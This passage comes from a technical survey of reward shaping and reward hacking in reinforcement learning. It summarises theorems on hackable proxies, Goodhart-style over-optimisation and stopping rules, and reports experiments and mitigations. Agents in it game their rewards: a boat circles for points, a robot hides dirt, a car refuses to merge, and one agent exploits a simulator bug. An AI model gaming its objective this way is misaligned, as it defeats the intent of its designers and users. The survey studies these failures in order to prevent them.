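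*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) adjusts each bonus only as much as needed to keep worse actions looking worse. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus. But the method uses the agent's own value estimates to identify worse actions, and those estimates can be wrong for much of training.

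### The same hint with and without protection

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents to cross a small grid divided by a wall or a strip of lava, with one gap in it. Stepping into the lava ended the episode. The agents had no memory and could see only the squares near them.

Two of the added rewards used the same information, the straight-line distance to the goal. One was potential-based, and the other rewarded the agent for getting closer without penalising it for moving away, like the reward that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circle. A third used the length of the shortest path through the gap as a potential. The table gives average success rates over 3 million steps of training, with ten runs for each entry:

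| Added reward | Wall | Lava | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 56% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 90% | 45% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 88% | 84% | 29% |
| Straight-line bonus, unprotected | 0% | 0% | 8% |

None of the 20 agents with the unprotected bonus learned either task. An agent can collect a bonus of 0.118 by moving back and forth between two squares, which takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this forever has a discounted value of about 2, while reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1. The result is strong evidence for the theorem because only the form of the reward differed.

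The table also shows that the theorem is little help in predicting learning. Both potentials have the same guarantee, but the straight-line one did not help on either task. On the lava grid, the straight-line potential often points at the lava, whereas the shortest path goes through the gap. The researchers needed a complete map to calculate that path, and having such a map is close to already having the solution.

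The potentials also made agents fall into lava more often early in training. With the straight-line potential, a state halfway to the goal has a potential of −0.5, and all final states have a potential of 0. Stepping into the lava from that state earns 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. An agent that dies receives the same total shaping reward as one that reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent hasn't learned this, and early crashes would matter on a real robot.

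Some agents never recovered from a bad start. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agents' view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops on the easier wall grid and never learned to solve it. All ten agents without shaping did learn. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small positive reward an agent gets for standing still when the potential is negative, so they added a constant to make the potential positive, as Müller and Kudenko recommend. Two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

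### A running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed and direction. They added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body 0.6 metres above the ground and moving both legs symmetrically. One group of agents received these as ordinary bonuses on every step, another received them in potential form, and a third received no added rewards.

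All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The agents with potentials learned slightly faster and did slightly better. Their results were also more consistent across ten runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary bonuses and 2.03 for no hints.

The clearest advantage of potentials appeared when the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Performance changed much less with potentials than with ordinary bonuses. When the ordinary bonuses were large, the robot ran less well to satisfy the hint, especially the one for staying upright, because a running robot has to lean. Designers spend so much time adjusting weights that this lower sensitivity could save more effort than a modest gain in speed.

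The version that worked was not quite the one in the theorem. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping reward, so Jeon and colleagues left it out and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

Because the discount factor was 0.99, the agent received the potential-based reward, which the guarantee covers, plus an ordinary bonus scaled to a hundredth of its full strength. The experiment supports shaping that is close to potential-based, but it doesn't test the exact guarantee.

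### Why unprotected shaping remains common

Jeon and colleagues report that most successful work in robotics still uses ordinary bonuses, and their own results suggest one reason. Robots trained with the ordinary height bonus ran at an average body height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those trained with the potential-based version averaged 0.639 metres. The difference might not matter to a designer who only wanted the target height to help the robot learn, but one who needed the robot to run at that height would want the bonus to change the best policy.

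Converting a reward that already works also takes effort, and the gain is uncertain. The designer has to handle the end of each episode correctly and check that the rest of the training software doesn't interfere with the cancellation. For instance, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a common tool that rescales rewards during training, which makes some of the theory's predictions approximate. A team that has tuned ordinary bonuses until its robot runs well may see little reason to start again.

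### When the original reward is wrong

The theorem holds for any original reward, so potential-based shaping does not correct the designer's mistakes. OpenAI's boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon because circling earned the highest score. If the designers had added a potential for progress around the course, circling would still have been the best policy for the combined reward. The boat might have finished a few races early in training, but a good enough algorithm would eventually have learned to circle instead. Osei's cleaning robot exploited its main reward in the same way, despite its potential-based shaping.

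A designer in this position has to change the main reward or add a term that alters the best policy. Potential-based shaping does not help, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

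## Proofs about when optimising an imperfect reward does harm

If the original reward leaves out something the designer cares about, an agent can earn more reward while doing worse at the real task.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

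J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return.

The definition depends on which policies the agent can choose from, but not on how it learns. Skalse and colleagues left learning out of it because learning is unpredictable. Agents often settle on policies that don't maximise their reward, and sometimes suddenly discover a very different way of earning it. An unhackable proxy would be safe in either case.

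### A robot that cleans some of the rooms

In the paper's main example, a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table shows four pairs of rewards, listing the rooms in that order:

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | A change that raises the proxy but does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to attic only |
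| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | From kitchen only to attic and bedroom |

In the second row, the change raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. The robot now cleans one room instead of two. In the fourth row, the proxy return rises from 1 to 2, while the true return falls from 3 to 2.5.

If every room is equally valuable, the owner can safely leave one room out of the reward but not two, however large the house is. With two rooms left out, the robot could stop cleaning both and clean one rewarded room instead. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for rooms of unequal value, so the owner would have to compare every set of rooms with every other set.

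A robot with the second proxy could still clean the whole house, because cleaning the other rooms doesn't lower its reward. Omissions matter more when the robot has to choose between rooms. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward that ignores some of the things the designer values can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof relies on certain assumptions, including that each further gain in one thing takes more away from the others.

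### Why almost any two rewards are hackable

So far the robot has either always cleaned a room or never cleaned it. Agents in training usually choose actions with some probability, which is enough to make the proxy in the first row hackable. Suppose the robot always cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it switches to cleaning the attic one day in ten and doing nothing on the other days, its proxy return rises to 0.1 and its true return falls to 0.1.

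Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with a finite number of states and actions, if the agent can use any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof is geometric. For each state and action, let F(s, a) be the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is then

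J = sum of F(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions.

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. Because the return is linear in these counts, policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface perpendicular to that direction.

Each reward has a flat surface of equal return through any policy that gives every action some probability. If the two rewards' surfaces differ, they cross, and in a wedge between them one return is higher and the other is lower than at the original policy. A small change of policy can move the agent into this wedge, so the rewards are hackable. If the surfaces are the same, linearity makes the two rewards' surfaces parallel everywhere, so the rewards rank policies either identically or in exactly the opposite order. Opposite rankings are also hackable.

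A small error in one weight is enough for some change in behaviour to raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability x and the kitchen with probability y. The true return is x + y, but the designer's proxy is x + 0.99y. If the robot changes x from 0.5 to 0.6 and y from 0.5 to 0.3995, the proxy return rises by about 0.0005 and the true return falls by 0.0005. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but the harm can be tiny.

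Potential-based terms pass this test because they change the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. For other terms, the theorem still applies if we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

### The exception for a finite list of policies

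If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the eight combinations of rooms, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, Skalse and colleagues start with the true reward and gradually change it into its opposite. Two policies must eventually tie and then swap places in the ranking. The reward at the first tie is unhackable, because no pair has swapped yet.

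In the house with three equally valuable rooms, the designer can start with the true reward and lower the reward for cleaning the kitchen. At 0, the agent earns the same whether it cleans the kitchen or leaves it dirty, which gives the safe proxy in the first row of the table. Below 0, the agent earns more by leaving it dirty, and the proxy becomes hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies, their visit counts do lie on one line, and any proxy that tells the two apart ranks them in either the same order as the true reward or the opposite order.

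The exception is of limited use to designers. Policy-gradient methods adjust probabilities continuously, so their policies don't come from a finite list. A Q-learning agent with a fixed rate of random moves does choose from a finite list, but the proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, and a designer who could write that reward down would have less need of a proxy.

### A partial reward can be hackable and still work

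The theorem applies to nearly every partial reward, including some that lead to the right behaviour. The partial reward for the grid in the first section was 0.5 for entering the right half, 0.5 for entering the lower half and 1 for the goal. Compare two agents, ignoring discounting:

| Agent | Partial reward | Goal-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enters both halves in every episode, never reaches the goal | 1 | 0 |
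| Reaches the goal in 40% of episodes, otherwise stays at the start | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two rewards rank these agents in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But a policy that always reaches the goal is best under both, and an agent that learns well will find such a policy.

This is the main objection to the definition. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. For example, an agent trained to wash dishes could in principle do far more good by solving climate change, but a dishwashing reward would give that policy a low return. The rewards are therefore hackable, even though the agent is very unlikely to start out solving climate change and then learn to wash dishes instead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call the definition "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and propose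 one based on how well the two rewards correlate under a base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition.

I find the objection convincing as a point about practice, though the theorem does rule out one hope.

Making the errors in a reward small doesn't guarantee that optimising it is safe. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the policies available to the agent or the amount of optimisation.

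### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the second option. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people try to maximise it. Under this principle, training a reinforcement learning agent on a proxy should improve the true return at first and then reduce it, a pattern called over-optimisation.

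Karwowski and colleagues explain this with the same geometry. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. They assume that training roughly follows the steepest path up the proxy. Inside the solid, that path goes straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face, it can't go any further that way, so it turns and continues along the face.

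The effect depends on the angle between the directions of the two rewards, measured within the space of possible visit counts. At 0°, the rewards rank policies identically. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the solid, the true return must rise until the path reaches the first face. The path then turns, and the true return may start to fall.

Suppose the robot now has time for only one room a day and chooses between the attic, the kitchen and doing nothing. Cleaning the kitchen is really worth 2 and cleaning the attic 1, but the designer has swapped the two numbers. The angle between these rewards is 60°. Training starts with a policy that chooses at random:

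| Stage of training | Attic | Kitchen | Nothing | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| First face | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first, the robot cleans the attic more by being idle less often, which improves both returns. Once it is never idle, it can clean the attic more only by cleaning the kitchen less. The proxy return keeps rising, but the true return falls back to where it started.

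An agent trained from scratch often starts with a nearly random policy, so even a badly flawed proxy can look good early in training. The risk of harm grows as training continues. Karwowski and colleagues proved that, along the path of steepest ascent, the proxy return gained per unit of change in the visit counts never increases. Each time the path turns, it points further from the direction of the proxy reward, which makes it more likely to lead away from the true reward too.

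### A rule for stopping in time

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training can stop before any fall. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (the steepest possible gain).

In the robot example, the path first gains proxy return at the steepest possible rate, then at half that rate after the turn. One half is less than sin 60° (about 0.87), so a designer who allows for an angle of 60° stops at the first face, where the true return is 1.33. Sin 30° is exactly one half, so a designer who is sure the angle is at most 30° can safely continue.

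The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within the angle. Suppose the designer's proxy is the same, but the robot breaks things in the kitchen, so the true reward is 1 for the attic, −1 for the kitchen and 0 for doing nothing. The angle is again 60°. Stopping at the first face now gives a true return of 0.33, while finishing training would give 1. A designer who knows only the proxy and the angle can't distinguish this case from the previous one.

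### How often the fall happened in random tasks

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on thousands of small generated tasks, including grids, cliffs, trees and environments with random transitions. For each task, they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then increased optimisation in steps.

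The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, counting falls of any size. The experiments used randomly blended rewards in tasks with at most a few hundred states. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and they may make fewer mistakes or the mistakes that are easiest to exploit, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often shaped rewards fail in practice. But a hackable proxy need not lead to a fall, since most of the proxies in these experiments didn't.

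The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but at a considerable cost. These figures average the results of two ways of limiting optimisation:

| Type of task | Average true reward lost by stopping | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Grids | 30% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Cliffs | 44% | 43% |

Stopping early increased the true reward in some runs, and the loss was smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where the true reward must not fall.

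Using it on a large task would also be difficult. The designer has to estimate the visit counts, which can take a lot of computation, and needs an upper limit on the angle between the imperfect reward and the true one, which nobody has written down. The designer can estimate the angle if experts can judge some of the agent's behaviour, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

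### Weaker standards that a proxy can meet

Recent work has looked for guarantees less strict than unhackability, and one approach is to ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes this approach for agents such as DreamerV3 that practise in a learned model of their environment. In this setting, the reward is correct but the model's predictions may be wrong. The paper proves that nearly all imperfect models are exploitable in the same sense that nearly all imperfect rewards are hackable, and its proof covers both cases.

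It then counts a disagreement only if the two policies' returns differ by more than ε in both the model and the real environment, in opposite directions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the result of any action are off by at most δ in total. There are no such disagreements if

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a δ of 0.001, this limits disagreements to about 10, when the highest possible return is 100. Even an accurate model can therefore be misleading over a long horizon.

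A similar calculation works for rewards. If a proxy never differs from the true reward by more than c on any step, a policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most c / (1 − γ). This limits how much the rewards can disagree about which of two policies is better. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by a very large amount in some states, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use.

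*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the one that scores best on a repaired proxy reward and a reference policy the designer already has. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy that scores best on the proxy has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. The proxy can still misrank other policies, but this matters less if the agent never uses them.

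Other results concern how far a proxy can be optimised before it does harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its setting, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. With less information, some proxy still improves on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

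The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers a proxy score that differs from the true value by a random error. Choosing the highest scores remains useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, but if extreme errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. These results hold for particular families of probability distributions, so we can't directly infer from them what will happen in a given task.

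In Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, the path can turn many times, and the true return could rise and fall more than once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a different setting, where a single number controls how strongly a system favours outputs with high proxy scores. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward in this setting has at most one turning point. A designer who can measure the true reward from time to time could then increase the optimisation gradually and stop at the first clear fall, without knowing the angle.

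## Experiments that measure over-optimisation

In ordinary training, a designer sees only the proxy return, so a fall in the true return can go unnoticed. Researchers can measure such a fall by writing two rewards for the same task, then training the agent on one and using the other only to score it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine proxies in four simulated environments, and also varied the agents' capability.

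### Nine flawed rewards

In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic environment, it each day raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient every five minutes. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies.

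A proxy could give the right considerations the wrong weights, use the wrong measure for a concept, or measure the right thing in too few places:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did the true return fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
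| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Health cost too small | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Measure | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes, gradually |

More capable agents therefore did worse on the true reward for five of the nine proxies.

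### The car that would not merge

The third traffic proxy shows how this happens. Cars on a slip road have to join a busy highway. For each car it controls, the agent observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then chooses the car's acceleration. The designer wants short commutes but rewards a high average speed. In the version used by *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the intended reward and the proxy also include the same terms for acceleration and the distance between cars, with the same weights.

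Small networks learned to merge the car onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road.

Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 24 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other nine travel at 30 and the average speed across all ten is 27. Over a one-kilometre stretch, merging gives an average commute of 42 seconds. If the tenth car waits ten minutes before it sets off, the average commute is about 93 seconds, and it grows without limit as the wait gets longer.

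Pan and colleagues graded 23 policies for this task and judged seven of them problematic. The policy they trusted as a safe comparison had only four hidden units. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent on average speed in a similar task, and its true return was about 25 times worse than that of a policy imitating human drivers.

### Four ways to make an agent more capable

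Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also tried three other changes, each in one environment.

In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true return rose at first and then fell, as in Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account. Yet the table counts this proxy as harmless, apparently because larger networks trained on it didn't get a lower true return. Testing a proxy against only one kind of capability, such as network size, can therefore miss a failure that appears with another, such as training time.

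In the traffic experiment, the agent could choose its acceleration more precisely, and in the epidemic experiment, more testing of the population gave the agent better information. The true return fell in both cases, though only slightly in the epidemic, while the proxy return stayed about the same. This is not over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the agents did not raise the proxy return. The extra capability may only have changed which of several policies with similar proxy returns they found.

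Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But they imposed these restrictions when few people were visibly ill, which could be politically damaging. Studying only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

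A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards gave little protection against over-optimisation. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes, once very early in training and once when the proxy return was highest. It was usually lower at the second measurement but still clearly positive, even in tasks where the true return had fallen.

Some flawed proxies worked well. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints. A few agents, though, found a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

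### Who decides which reward is true

In Pan and colleagues' glucose task, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the lower risk saved.

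Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but reversed the roles, making health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy. An agent that protects the patient by spending freely on insulin would therefore be judged to be reward hacking in one study and succeeding in the other. The researchers know the true reward in these experiments only because they defined it.

These experiments can test what happens when two particular rewards diverge, and which changes to the agent make the divergence worse. They can't show how often rewards diverge in practice, because Pan and colleagues built their proxies to be flawed, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that agents would exploit the proxy unless something prevented it. That is sensible for testing a remedy, but it makes "five out of nine" useless as an estimate of a failure rate.

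Most of these proxies also misstate the goal, whereas a shaping term is meant as a hint. A designer who adds hints to a sparse reward can still use the sparse reward as a second score. Wang and colleagues compared these two scores to warn of reward hacking, with thresholds of 0.5 for the average shaped return and 20% for the success rate.

### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* starts from a *reference policy*, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy. A mediocre result is therefore not hacking if its true return at least matches the reference policy's.

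Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes among human drivers, who hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. The correlation breaks down because the agent goes where the reference policy almost never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

A gain is the new policy's average reward per step minus the reference policy's, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits across states and actions. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

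Suppose the new policy spends half its time in situations where the reference policy spends 1% of its time, and visits all other situations in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Then χ² is about 24 and its square root is 4.9. If r is 0.8, the proxy return has to rise by about 3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true return.

The bound suggests training the agent to maximise

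proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²).

The penalty grows as the correlation weakens. The algorithm cannot calculate the visit frequencies in a large task, so it trains a second neural network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimates the ratios from that network's output.

Many systems instead use the KL divergence, which penalises rare situations less. If the reference policy spent only 0.01% of its time in the situations above, √χ² would rise from 4.9 to 50, while the KL divergence would rise from 1.6 to 3.9.

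### Why it matters where the agent goes

A simpler penalty compares only the actions the two policies would choose in each state, but small differences in action can add up over a long episode. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving a safe region on each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance. They nearly always act alike, yet after 100 steps the reference policy is still in the region 37% of the time, while the new policy is still there only 13% of the time.

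The glucose task has the same problem. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions, but it lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, a penalty on actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement.

They compared both kinds of penalty in four environments. Three were versions of Pan and colleagues' tasks, and the fourth was a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The table gives the median true return over five runs, with the best result for each kind of penalty:

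| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.20 | −73,400 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, penalty on visits | −1,150 | −10.24 | −47,600 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented reward hacking in every environment, but the amount that agents still improved over the reference policy varied a lot. In the traffic and glucose environments, they achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic environment, they achieved only 21%.

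### Choosing the strength of the penalty

These results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers used the true return to choose the best penalty strength. In the traffic task, a strength of 0.00001 gave a return of −54,350, hardly better than no penalty. Four times that strength gave the best result, and twenty times gave −1,850, most of the way back to the reference policy's return.

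*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* does not use the true return. It trains agents for the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, then picks the correlation whose agent does best in its own worst case. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 in the traffic task to 0.9 in the glucose task. The paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the correlation, and that it is unclear which worst case is the meaningful one. It also found that the original method undertrained the network that compares the agent's visits with the reference policy's, so agents still reached states that the reference policy rarely visited.

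Sometimes no penalty strength will work. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy return of 10, a good policy has a proxy return of 20 at a distance of 2 from the reference policy, and an exploit has a proxy return of 50 at a distance of 3. The good policy beats the reference policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 5, but it beats the exploit only if that penalty is above 30.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked for this conflict in four gridworlds, with ten runs and four versions of the calculation. In one gridworld, no penalty worked in any run. In a tomato-watering task, a penalty worked in at most 30% of runs. This differs from the good tomato result above, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different reference policies, and Opryshko and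 colleagues compared finished policies without training any agents under the penalty.

### What a beginner could stay close to

The reference policies in *Correlated Proxies* all contained knowledge of the task. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the glucose policy imitated a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the epidemic policy imitated a mixture of government strategies and hand-written ones. In these three environments, the agents started training as copies of the reference policy. For the tomato task, the researchers trained the reference policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random.

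An agent that learns from scratch has only its initial random behaviour as a reference. On the grid from the first section, a random agent collects the bonus for moving right or down on nearly half its steps but reaches the goal on only about one step in 3,100. The correlation between the shaped reward and the goal reward is therefore only about 0.05, ignoring discounting. The proxy gain in standard deviations cannot exceed √χ², and at this correlation the bound guarantees an improvement only if the gain is within about 0.15% of that maximum, so the penalty in effect prevents learning.

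A random reference policy also sets a very low standard, and the designer wants training to do more than beat it. In the 20-choice lock, the random policy succeeds once in a million episodes, so an agent that never opens the lock does almost as well.

Opryshko and colleagues found a better use for random behaviour. Their method doesn't keep the agent close to a policy. It keeps the agent's idea of what is rewarding close to what it learned from early, exploit-free data. When a new step brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm:

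1. makes two copies of the agent
2. trains one copy with the new step included and the other without it
3. scores both copies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value
4. discards the new step if including it led to a lower score.

In three simulated robot tasks, data from a random policy was enough to start with. One exploit used a hidden button that gave a reward of 50 after a robot arm stayed in a small region for 15 consecutive frames, which is unlikely to happen with random movements. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train. A simpler version, which learned the reward from the early data and then froze it, did just as well in five of the study's seven tasks.

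The method has a serious weakness with shaped rewards. A random agent on the grid collects the bonus from its first few steps, so it would learn from its early data that the bonus is part of the task. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with CoastRunners, where their filter would not reject circling if the agent had already learned to value the targets. In the four gridworlds, random exploration found the exploits quickly, so they had to collect the early data in a version of the environment without the exploits.

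### Penalising a known exploit

If the designer knows how the agent exploits the reward, a direct penalty is simpler. Osei added one to the cleaning task in which a robot hid dirt under rugs. The robot gained 1 from the sensor for covering dirt but now lost 2 for doing so. It also lost 2 for holding undelivered dirt at the end of an episode. Potential-based shaping guided the robot towards dirt and then the bin.

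Without the penalty, the robot's final policy covered two patches and delivered no dirt, whereas with the penalty it covered no patches and delivered two of the four units of dirt. The sensor's score was 23 in both cases, so the proxy did not reflect the improvement.

Besides having the penalty, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt. In an earlier version, the software accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the robot apparently still had trouble finding the longer route to the bin through random exploration.

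Osei also proved that the sensor's total gain equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised events. A strict limit on those events would therefore guarantee a minimum true return for any given sensor score, but the experiment used a fixed penalty, which does not. The accounting shows that the second robot still had one penalised event, so it must have picked up one unit of dirt and never delivered it, although the paper describes its final policy as free of this behaviour.

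### Taking the shaping out

Another remedy is to remove the shaping terms. Liu, Summa and colleagues did this in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for agents trained to withstand errors in the reward. Such training covers every reward within some distance of the given one, but many of these differ only by a potential-based term and so rank policies identically. The method learns that term and subtracts it. Across eight tasks and two versions of the training, this raised the average return in every case, by 9% to 108%.

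The researchers also trained a simulated two-legged robot on a reward with random errors that could favour walking backwards, then scored it on the correct reward. The average return was −188 with the potential-based part removed, −207 with half of it restored and −260 with all of it restored. This supports their explanation, but the same kind of agent scored about 3,386 without the errors, so even the best version almost completely failed. The experiment measures resistance to random errors and does not show how far an agent can safely optimise one flawed proxy.

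During training, the designer can phase out hints that are not potential-based. On the grid, where the goal reward is 1, the best policy changes only after the designer reduces the bonus from 1 to about 0.02. The agent then has to unlearn its loop, and if it hasn't yet found the goal, it loses its only guidance. Behboudian and colleagues faced the same timing problem when they phased out advice.

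### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What the designer needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Occasional measurements of the true return | Any improvement that would have come later |
| Stay near a known policy | A competent policy and the right penalty strength | From about 15% to 79% of the possible improvement in three realistic tasks |
| Filter new experience | Early data without exploits | 1.8 to 4.2 times the training time in robot tasks |
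| Penalise the exploit | Knowledge of the exploit | A new penalty for each exploit |
| Phase out the hints | A correct task reward and a schedule | Lost guidance if the hints end too soon |
| Revise the reward | A test of task success | Up to 50% more training episodes in Wang and colleagues' system |

Stopping early loses little reward if the designer can measure the true return. The provable stopping rule doesn't require this measurement, but using it lost a large part of the true reward in many of Karwowski and colleagues' tasks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing the policies' actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

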